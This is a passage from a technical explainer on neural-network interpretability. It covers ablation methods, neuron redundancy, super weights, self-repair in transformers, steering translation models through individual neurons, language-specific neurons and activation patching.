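A probe may detect tense in a neuron that the rest of the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses the neuron, an experimenter can ablate it, which means removing its contribution during a run, and measure how much worse the output becomes. The same test works on a single weight, or on a larger scale by skipping a layer or switching off an attention head in a translation model.

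### What to put in the neuron's place

The next layer multiplies each neuron's value by a weight, so it always needs some number, and the experimenter has to choose one. Most early studies chose zero, which is not as neutral as it looks. A neuron's activation *a* is the sum of two terms,

*a* = *ā* + (*a* − *ā*)

where *ā* is its average over many inputs. Only the second term varies, so only the second term can carry information about the input. Mean ablation replaces *a* with *ā* and removes just that term. Zero ablation removes the average as well. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Setting it to 5 changes the next layer's input by at most 0.1 times the weight, but setting it to 0 changes that input by about 5 times the weight. Zeroing may therefore ruin the output even though the neuron's value hardly depends on the sentence.

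Zero can also have a meaning, as in the position neuron that Dalvi and colleagues found. Its values near zero stand for the middle of a sentence, so setting it to zero marks every word as being there. Replacing a neuron's value with its average can also be unrealistic, since a neuron that is always −1 or +1 may average 0, a value it never takes. Resample ablation instead copies the neuron's value from a run on another input. This value is realistic but carries information about the wrong sentence, so experimenters usually average the results over several replacements.

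Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They studied how language models judge statements true or false, using pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. If a neuron has the value *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, with midpoint *m* and difference *Δ* = *a*′ − *a*, then replacing *a* with any value *v* gives a dose of

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/*Δ*

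A dose of *λ* = 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite statement. If a neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero gives *λ* = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does. For a neuron with the values 1 and −1, zeroing gives *λ* = 0, so the same intervention that reverses the signal in the first neuron erases it in the second.

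### Two copies of one bit

Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and the next layer outputs "plural" whenever A + B is at least 1. A third neuron, C, is connected to nothing. Half of the nouns are plural.

| Neurons set to zero | Output for plural nouns | Output for singular nouns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | plural | singular | 100% |
| A | plural | singular | 100% |
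| B | plural | singular | 100% |
| C | plural | singular | 100% |
| A and C | plural | singular | 100% |
| A and B | singular | singular | 50% |

Removing either neuron A or neuron B alone does not reduce accuracy, but removing both reduces it to 50%, the same as guessing. An experimenter who removes one neuron at a time cannot distinguish A from C, which is unused, so finding no effect from removing a neuron does not show that the network doesn't use it.

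Single ablations can also overstate the combined effect of removing neurons. If the next layer outputs "plural" only when A + B is 2, removing either neuron lowers accuracy by 50 points, and so does removing both. The separate losses add up to 100 points, twice the joint loss. The joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses measures how much the two neurons depend on each other. It is +50 when either copy is enough and −50 when the next layer needs both. Measuring it for every pair among 500 neurons would take 124,750 joint ablations, and there are too many larger groups to test without some way of choosing candidates. Redundancy may also be one reason Antverg and Belinkov's ablations in multilingual BERT failed.

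Large language models can behave in a similar way. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identified sets of critical neurons in six models, mostly in feed-forward blocks in the outer layers. Zeroing one of these neurons had very little effect. As more were zeroed, performance stayed nearly normal up to a threshold, then suddenly collapsed. Spare copies of the same information would produce this pattern, but so would damage that builds up until the later layers can no longer work with their input.

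### Matching neurons across translation models

Bau and colleagues wanted to rank neurons for removal without using grammatical labels. They reasoned that separately trained translation models learn similar properties, so an important neuron in one model should have a counterpart in others. They trained 18 networks: three translation models for each of five target languages, and three English autoencoders. They trained the three networks in each group on different parts of the data, then recorded the activations of every encoder's top layer on the same words.

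Let *x*[*m*, *i*] be the activations of neuron *i* in model *m*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between two neurons, which runs from −1 to 1. The maximum correlation score is

MaxCorr(*m*, *i*) = max |*ρ*(*x*[*m*, *i*], *x*[*m*′, *j*])|

where the maximum is over every neuron *j* in every other model *m*′. The sign does not matter, since one model may use positive values for the past tense and another negative ones. MinCorr also finds the best match in each of the other models, but keeps the weakest of these matches. A neuron whose best matches in two other models are 0.95 and 0.30 has a MaxCorr of 0.95 and a MinCorr of 0.30. One with matches of 0.80 and 0.80 scores 0.80 on both, so it ranks lower by MaxCorr and higher by MinCorr.

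Both scores compare single neurons with single neurons. The regression ranking instead predicts each neuron from all the neurons of another model and ranks the neurons with the smallest error first. Suppose one model has a neuron for tense, while another records tense and number along the two diagonals from the opening example. If tense and number vary independently and equally, the tense neuron's correlation with either neuron of the other model is only 1/√2 (about 0.71), but regression on both neurons predicts it perfectly.

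The last method, SVCCA, allows the information to be spread over many neurons in both models. It reduces each model's activity to the principal components that account for 99% of the variance, then applies canonical correlation analysis to find matching directions. It therefore ranks directions instead of neurons.

### What translations lose

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder as usual, set the chosen neurons to zero for every source word, and then ran the decoder. Because the encoder had already finished, the test measures what the decoder depends on in the encoder's final states. In an English-Spanish model, removing the top 50 of the 500 neurons by MaxCorr, MinCorr or regression lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. The top neurons by MaxCorr also mattered far more than the bottom ones in models translating into French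 and Chinese.

Removing five SVCCA directions caused a drop of about 15 points, nearly as much as removing 50 neurons. Each direction can combine all 500 neurons, so this does not mean that the decoder depends on only five of them. Much of the information the decoder depends on is concentrated in a few directions, but it may be spread over many neurons.

The top neurons or directions in each ranking also encoded different information. For each of the top ten, Bau and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in its activity was explained by the word's position and how much by the word itself. Eight of the ten MinCorr neurons mainly followed position, which accounted for 92% of the variation in one of them. Nine of the ten SVCCA directions and seven of the ten regression neurons mainly followed the word itself. They concluded that a few neurons can represent position because it is a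 simple property, while information about the word is often distributed over several.

Some single neurons followed the word very closely, and in one of them word identity accounted for 96% of the variation in activation. But this figure measures how well the word predicts the neuron's activation, which is much easier than predicting the word from the activation. A neuron that is always 1 for nouns and 0 for everything else would score 100% but could not distinguish *table* from *chair*. The high scores of single neurons are therefore compatible with a distributed code for words.

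Even models with the same design can differ in how they localise a property. Bau and colleagues looked for neurons that detect whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets, and measured them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In 13 of the 15 translation models, one neuron scored clearly higher than the rest. For example, the best neuron in one English-Chinese model scored 0.76 and the second best 0.38. In the other two models, the best neurons scored only 0.37 and 0.38, and the second best scored almost as high. One of these two was an English-French model, although both of the other English-French models had one neuron that scored clearly higher than the rest.

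Matching neurons across models also shows which properties depend on the task. A tense neuron in an English-Arabic model had a correlation of 0.66 with its best match in the other Arabic models and 0.69, ignoring the sign, with its best match in the French ones. The correlation was 0.51 for the Chinese models and 0.33 for the autoencoders. Chinese verbs have no tense endings, and an autoencoder can copy a verb without working out its tense.

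Dalvi and colleagues applied the MaxCorr method to their own translation models. Removing the top 50 neurons (2.5%) again lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Simpler rankings, such as sorting neurons by how much they vary, shared less than a tenth of their top 50 with the MaxCorr ranking, and removing their top neurons did less damage.

They also removed neurons in the order their probes ranked them for parts of speech and semantic tags. This did more damage than removing the bottom MaxCorr neurons but less than removing the top ones. Removing semantic neurons did slightly more damage than removing part-of-speech neurons. The translation model therefore uses some of the neurons that help a probe predict grammar, but depends more on others.

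In the language models, removing the top neurons by MaxCorr likewise raised perplexity much more than removing the bottom ones. A network that distributes its information widely should lose less when a few neurons are removed, but these results can't show whether the translation models or the language models lost more, because BLEU and perplexity have no common unit. BLEU compares whole translations with reference translations and cannot fall below 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct words, and it has no upper limit. If an ablation makes every correct word ten times less likely, perplexity rises tenfold, for example from 20 to 200, but no formula converts that rise into BLEU points.

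The ablations also damage different parts of the two kinds of model. Removing neurons from a translation model's encoder leaves the decoder intact, so it can still continue a sentence fluently from the words it has already generated. In a language model, the damaged layers are the same ones that make the predictions. These experiments therefore cannot settle whether translation models distribute information more than language models do.

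### Number units and spare heads

The best-known case of localised grammar from this period concerns number agreement. To choose between *is* and *are* after *the keys to the old wooden cabinet*, a model must retain the fact that *keys* is plural. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz and colleagues found that an LSTM trained only to predict words carries this information over long distances in two hidden-state neurons. A third neuron, which tracks sentence structure, has the largest weights of any neuron feeding the gates of these two units, and it seems to control when they store and release number information.

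Researchers could, by contrast, remove most attention heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied the output of each head in a translation encoder by an adjustable gate and trained the gates with a penalty for every gate left open. In an English-Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. The heads with specialised roles, many of which had a linguistic interpretation, were the last to be removed. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained translation models and from BERT without retraining them. Removing many of the heads made no significant difference, and some layers needed only one.

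With trained gates, the model can adapt as it loses heads, so the result shows that ten encoder heads are enough for a good translation model, but not that the original model used only ten. Removing heads from an already trained model is closer to an ordinary ablation. Even when the model still performs well, neither method shows whether the removed heads were unused or held information that other heads also had.

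*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examined this in a simplified mathematical model in which the number of useful features is known. With *H* heads and *F* hidden features, about *H* − *F* heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one for each feature. In this model, easy pruning indicates surplus heads, and the few that remain are strongly specialised. The number of useful features in a real translation model is unknown, so it can't be compared with the ten heads that remained after pruning.

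### Single weights that the whole model needs

The most extreme localisation so far involves single weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight out of billions to zero can make a language model's perplexity about a thousand times higher and reduce its accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing. The paper calls these super weights. Apple, where some of the research took place, reports in a summary of the work that Llama-7B has one such weight. Removing thousands of the model's other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, makes it only slightly worse.

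Finding a super weight takes one run of the model. They lie in the matrix *W* that turns the inner activations *x* of a feed-forward block into its output *y*, usually in an early layer. Each output is a sum,

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ

so if *x*ⱼ and *y*ᵢ are both enormous, the likely cause is the single weight *W*ᵢⱼ. In Llama-7B, it connects inner neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. The resulting spike, or super activation, stays at the same coordinate through the later layers, at a constant size, whatever the prompt is. One of its effects is to make common function words less likely. Without the super weight, their probability shoots up and words with more content become less likely.

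Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test at the published locations in five models and found the effect in all of them.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
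| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. OLMo-7B still did much better than that after its perplexity had risen by a factor of more than 4,000, probably because ranking four given answers is easier than writing text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in each of 1,000 different passages, so the spikes do not depend on the prompt.

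Subramanian and colleagues also tested five other models, including Gemma-2-9B and three smaller or newer Llama models, and found no effect. They concluded that some language models can lose their super weights without harm. However, they chose which weights to remove from these models by size rather than by looking for spikes. Removing large weights is often harmless even in Llama-7B, so these models may still have super weights elsewhere.

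Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for spikes in four mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. All four models had spikes, but zeroing the suspected weights stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherent text. Wesel suspects that training usually prevents super weights by spreading the work evenly over the experts, and that Qwen3-MoE is an exception because it balances the work over larger batches of text. This explanation comes from a company blog and is based on a single exception, and nobody has tested it by training matched models. The three weights in Qwen3-MoE belonged to experts already known to be critical. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found a very small number of such experts in many open models, so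 a model may depend on a few whole experts even if no single weight is indispensable.

Removing a super weight destroys the model's answer to "What is the capital of France?", but it also destroys grammar, arithmetic and everything else, so the lost answer is not evidence that the weight stores the model's knowledge. A super activation is nearly the same for every prompt, which makes it almost all *ā* in the earlier equation. It can therefore carry hardly any information about the input. The later layers depend on it as a constant, so replacing it with its average should do little harm.

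Removing a part shows that it stores one kind of information only if the removal damages that information and spares the rest. For example, removing a unit that encodes plural number should harm agreement with plural subjects but not the choice between *Paris* and *Rome*. Suppressing a neuron that stores information about one person should not change answers about other people. BLEU and perplexity average over everything a model does, so a large change in either doesn't show whether the part stored specific information or was needed for everything.

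### Later layers that make up for a loss

Some parts of a network seem unimportant because other parts compensate when they are removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter language model at DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They also calculated each layer's direct effect, which is how much the layer itself adds to the score of the model's chosen word. Removing a middle layer lowered the score by much less than its direct effect, because changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss.

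Self-repair took two forms. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, as if compensating for the removed component. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not depend on dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, with

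self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. For some words, the repair was larger than the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

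Part of the repair is simply arithmetic. Before it calculates word scores, a Transformer divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. If no other part responds, the score changes by

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

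Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so rescaling by 2% hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they warn that this figure is rough. For one head they examined, zero ablation shortened the stream on every word tested, while resample ablation did so on 91%. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the divisor fixed.

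Real models also have backups. Given *Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to*, the small version of GPT-2 predicts *Mary*, and three attention heads help to copy the name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the score of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one. Removing the three heads lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This is close to the example of neurons A and B, except that the backups contribute something even when the other heads are intact.

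Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an idle part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A ranking scores 1 if it puts every known backup above every other head, and 0.5 is chance. Theirs scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model. Keeping the divisor fixed raised the score to 0.98, so rescaling does not explain these backups.

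Whether a backup switches on when it is needed is less clear. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is a force that was there all along. In four language models, one or two feed-forward neurons carried over half of the effect that distinguishes true from false statements. As Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose *λ* applied to these core neurons, the contribution of a later part followed a nearly straight line,

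*E*(*λ*) = own contribution + *γλ*

Parts with a negative *γ* are counterweights. For example, a part whose own contribution is 0.2 and whose *γ* is −0.5 lowers the score by 0.3 in the intact model, where *λ* is 1. When the experimenter removes the core signal, so that *λ* is 0, the same part raises the score by 0.2. Both results follow from the same rule, although these two points alone could wrongly suggest that the part's function had changed. Of the 81 later parts tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a positive slope. The lines also predicted results at intermediate doses that were not used to fit them, which would be unlikely if the parts switched on at a threshold.

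The evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and the parts studied were chosen because their outputs favour or suppress words such as *true* and *wrong*, so the proportion of counterweights elsewhere could be quite different. In GPT-2's name task, though, seven of the ten heads the test could be applied to followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contribute more as more of the main heads are removed, which fits a gradual response better than a switch.

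A part that counteracts another can hide the other's importance, even when no part holds a copy of the other's information. Suppose part P raises the score of the right word by 1, and part N responds to P by lowering the score by 0.7. Removing P also stops N's response, so the score falls by only 0.3, and P looks as if it has a backup. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by removing N alone, which raises the score by 0.7, whereas removing an unneeded copy would leave it unchanged.

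## Changing neuron values to steer the output

Deleting a neuron shows only whether the output gets worse, while setting it to a chosen value can test a more specific prediction. If a neuron in the encoder represents tense, giving it the value it usually has for present-tense verbs should change the Spanish for *supported* to the Spanish for *supports* and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. This test would exclude super weights, because changing one disrupts the whole output, as well as neurons that have no effect on the decoder.

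### Controlling a translation with one to five neurons

Bau and colleagues tried this on an English-Spanish model. They used automatic tools to label the tense, number and gender of words in English sentences and their Spanish translations, and to match each English word with its Spanish counterpart. For each neuron in the encoder, they fitted a small classifier that predicts the property of the Spanish word from the neuron's value at the English word. (For their ablations, they had instead ranked neurons by how well they matched neurons in other models.) They then encoded each sentence as usual, changed the best neuron or neurons at the word in question, and ran the decoder. The new value was

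*α* = *µ*₁ + *β*(*µ*₁ − *µ*₂)

where *µ*₁ is the neuron's average for the original property, *µ*₂ is its average for the desired one, and *β* sets the size and direction of the change. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 for the past tense and 0.2 for the present. To turn past into present, *β* = −1 gives *α* = 0.2, the usual value for the present, and *β* = −2 gives 0.8, which overshoots it by the same distance again. An attempt succeeded if the matching Spanish word had the desired property.

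For tense, they changed only the single best neuron. The table shows what happened to the verbs.

| Attempted change | Desired tense | Original tense | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) |
| Present to past | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) |

In both directions, the original tense disappeared from more than 90% of the translations. The success rates differ mainly because the model more often produced a word with no tense when the target was the past tense. Some of those verbs may have had tenseless translations, such as infinitives or nouns, before the change. At the best success rate, BLEU fell by about 2 points. Even perfect control would lower BLEU somewhat, since the reference translations keep the original tense.

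Number and gender were harder to control. The best success rates were 37% for number and 21% for gender, each with five neurons, and changing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues conjectured that number and gender are more distributed than tense.

That may be right, but other explanations fit the same figures. Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model can only change the gender of *partes* ("parties") by using a different noun. In one successful example it switched to *partidos*, and in another it replaced *cuestiones* ("questions") with *temas*. If Spanish has no suitable synonym of the other gender, the attempt will fail even if only a few neurons encode gender. Also, English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a neuron that predicts the gender of the Spanish word may mostly reflect which English word is being translated.

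Number may be hard to control because Bau and colleagues changed the state of only one word. In *these reports are*, the words on either side of the noun also indicate the plural, and the decoder can use their states through attention. Number would then be redundant across words, whether or not it is distributed over neurons. Shifting all 500 neurons at the noun together would help to show whether distribution over neurons or redundancy across words makes number hard to control. This should succeed much more often than shifting five if number is distributed over the neurons, but it should help little if the neighbouring words are the obstacle. The tense results also suggest caution about using success rates to measure localisation, because changing the same neuron succeeded 67% of the time in one direction and 49% in the other.

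Some of the published examples also needed extreme values. To put *The committee supported the efforts of the authorities* into the present tense, Bau and colleagues set the tense neuron to −1 in the Russian model, −20 in the French one and −50 in the Chinese one. An LSTM's hidden-state neurons normally stay between −1 and 1. At −50, the Chinese model produced an expression meaning "is supporting", so the neuron can affect something like tense in the decoder's output. The example does not show that the decoder relies on this effect when the neuron is in its normal range. Extreme values can also ruin the meaning. As the experimenters raised the value of a neuron for grammatical number, the translation of *The interested parties* changed from the plural *Las partes interesadas* to the correct singular *La parte interesada*, and finally to *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but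 nonsense.

### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov describe two pitfalls in studies of single neurons. One is confusing the quality of a neuron ranking with the quality of its probe. The other is that researchers often judge neurons by the information a probe can read from them, without checking whether the model uses it. To check this in multilingual BERT, Antverg and Belinkov changed the values of selected neurons in one layer and looked at the word the model then predicted.

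A changed prediction shows only that the model used something in those neurons. They therefore also measured how often the new word had the "correct lemma, wrong value", the lemma being a word's base form. Let *D*(*h*) be the word that the remaining layers predict from a hidden state *h*, *L* the lemma of a word, and *A* its value for the property under study. Changing *h* to *h*′ has the intended effect if

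*L*(*D*(*h*′)) = *L*(*D*(*h*)) and *A*(*D*(*h*′)) ≠ *A*(*D*(*h*))

The score is the share of all predictions that change in the intended way. In an experiment on tense, changing *makes* to *made* counts as a success, but changing it to *make* does not. Changing it to *prepared* also fails, because the tense is right but the lemma is wrong.

To change a word from value *z* to value *z*′, they shifted each selected neuron *j* by a multiple of the difference between its averages for the two values:

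*h*′ⱼ = *h*ⱼ + *α*ⱼ(*q*ⱼ(*z*′) − *q*ⱼ(*z*))

With *α*ⱼ = 1, a neuron at its average for masculine words would move to its average for feminine ones. Antverg and Belinkov set *α*ⱼ to 8 for the top-ranked neuron and to smaller values for lower-ranked ones. They had tried maximum values from 1 to 12 and found that small ones changed few words as intended, while large ones caused more errors of other kinds.

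Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were wrong in the intended way. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made 1% of predictions wrong, none of them in the intended way. Zeroing removes some of the evidence that a word is feminine but does not supply evidence that it is masculine. In most tests, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 had no effect. When zeroing more neurons did cause errors, the model mostly predicted common words such as *and* and *if*, or stray punctuation.

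The next table compares three ways of choosing which neurons to change. For layer 2, it gives the share of intended changes at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Property | Probe weights | Gaussian search | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
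| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian search had found the best small sets for probing, but it does worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. However, the comparison favours ranking by the difference of means, because the intervention shifts neurons in proportion to that difference, so the ranking selects the ones that move furthest. Moving every set by the same total distance would have been fairer.

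In these results, gender is no harder to change than number. The percentages are not directly comparable with those of Bau and colleagues, since BERT is not translating, and Spanish adjectives can change gender while keeping their lemma. But one would expect this difference between the models if gender was hard to change in the translation model partly because it required a different noun.

### Language-specific neurons

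Multilingual language models are convenient for this kind of experiment because it is easy to check which language the output is in. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to particular languages. They ran texts in seven languages through several models and recorded, for each neuron, the share of words in each language *k* for which its activation was above zero. Dividing these shares by their sum gives numbers *p*ₖ that add up to one, and their entropy is

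*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

This entropy is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and log 7 (about 1.95) if it is equally active in all seven. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required each neuron to be active on a large share of the words in at least one language (more than 51.5% in the largest model).

In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. The 1% cut-off determines this total, so it doesn't show how many language-specific neurons the model has. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. The term "language-specific" is also loose, because a neuron that is active in two or three languages can qualify as specific to each. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.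 English had 836 neurons, while each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154.

Most of the neurons were near the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the final four layers had more than 1,000 each. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages had the most similar vectors in the layers between the two ends. Tang and colleagues infer that the lowest layers convert each language into a shared representation and the highest layers convert that representation back into words.

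Zeroing one language's neurons mainly raised perplexity on that language, but it also made the model worse in related languages. When GPT-4 rated LLaMA-2's answers from 1 to 10, zeroing the French neurons lowered the average for French from 4.19 to 2.50 and for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29. Zeroing the neurons for Simplified Chinese made the model answer in a mix of traditional characters and English.

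Activating the neurons reduced a common fault, in which the model answers in a different language from the question. Tang and colleagues raised each neuron to its average value for the desired language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 73% to 90% for French. They also made the model answer a Spanish question in Chinese by zeroing the Spanish neurons and activating the Chinese ones.

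Changing language-specific neurons seems to help models much less with understanding a language than with the narrower task of choosing the output language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) changed these neurons while models answered questions about a text or judged whether one sentence follows from another. For languages with little training data, accuracy rose by less than one point. The paper suggests that the neurons also serve other purposes, which limits what adjusting them can achieve. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) offers a different view of shared neurons. It identified neurons that move hidden states between language-specific and shared regions of activation space. Many of these were not specific to one language, perhaps because the hidden states of related languages move in similar ways.

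The entropy method also misses neurons that distinguish languages by how strongly they respond. A neuron that is always positive, but twice as high for French as for anything else, has the maximum entropy. A negative activation counts as no activity, so differences between negative values disappear as well. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of a neuron's values in each language. For languages *k* and *m* with distributions *p*ₖ and *p*ₘ, the overlap is

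*S*(*k*, *m*) = ∫ min(*p*ₖ(*v*), *p*ₘ(*v*)) d*v*

which is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method divides the languages into the two groups with the least overlap between them, and keeps the neuron if even the closest pair across the divide overlaps very little. The smaller group is the language or languages to which the neuron is specific.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 2,972 neurons specific to a single language, compared with 4,587 from the entropy method. Only 27 were specific to Chinese, but another 232 were shared by Chinese and Japanese. Setting these shared neurons to their average values for the other languages raised the average negative log-probability of the correct words by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. A search for neurons specific to Chinese would therefore miss most of the neurons the model relies on for Chinese.

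For English, the choice of replacement value matters a great deal. Zeroing its 188 neurons raised the same measure for English by only 0.011, while setting them to their averages for the other languages raised it by 1.466, which more than quadruples perplexity. Most of these neurons have slightly negative averages for English, so zero is close to an ordinary English value, whereas their averages for other languages are much further from that value. The negative averages may also help explain why Tang and colleagues found so few English neurons, a scarcity they attributed to the dominance of English in the training data.

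The 2026 study included a control that the comparison of rankings in BERT lacked. It shifted the values of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, and this had only about 1% of the effect. The damage therefore depends on which neurons the experimenters change, not just on how far they shift the values.

Moving the output into English and moving it out also seem to depend on different neurons. In tests that switched the language of generated text, the English neurons with positive averages moved the output into English 96% of the time but out of English only 15% of the time. Those with negative averages moved it into English 71% of the time and out of English 75% of the time.

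### Copying activations from one run to another

In activation patching, an experimenter copies a value from another run instead of calculating a new one. Suppose a model completes *The Eiffel Tower is in* with *Paris* and *The Colosseum is in* with *Rome*. The experimenter saves the activation of one part, such as an attention head, from the first run and inserts it at the same place in the second. If the model now outputs *Paris*, that part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

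Copying a whole neuron is too crude if a property lies along a direction. In the opening example, where tense and number lie along two diagonals, copying *x*₁ from a past singular into a present plural changes the number as well as the tense. Subspace patching copies only the position along a chosen direction. If *v* is a vector of length 1, *h* the activation in the current run and *h*′ the activation in the other run, the patched activation is

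*h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v*

Patching along the tense diagonal changes tense but not number. In a real network, researchers don't know *v* in advance, so they often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts *v* by training until the patched model gives the predicted answers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, includes this method.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a search can find a direction that controls the output even though the model does not normally use it. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three neurons:

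*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*) and *y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output. Suppose we patch a run with *x* = 1 from a run with *x* = 5 along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out the third neuron. Because the first neuron differs between the two runs, the patch changes the second neuron too, and the activation goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had changed the third neuron from 1 to 5.

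This effect can easily arise in feed-forward blocks. In the small GPT-2, each block has 3,072 inner neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its inner activity cannot affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used the name task in which GPT-2's backup heads appeared, where *Mary* is the right answer and *John* is the repeated name. Earlier work had shown that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to avoid that name. Copying the signal from a sentence with the names in the other order should therefore make the model answer *John*.

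They searched for a direction with this effect inside the feed-forward block of layer 8 (counting from 0), which contributes almost nothing to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the two names are tied.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in margin | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
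|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction still works without the part that the relevant later heads cannot read, but the feed-forward direction loses most of its effect. Copying the feed-forward block's whole activation slightly helps the model choose the right name. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so the effect can hardly depend on what the block has learned. They expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two parts that communicate through the residual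 stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". They pointed out that the test would also label the true direction in the three-neuron network, (0, 0, 1), an illusion, because it too has an unconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

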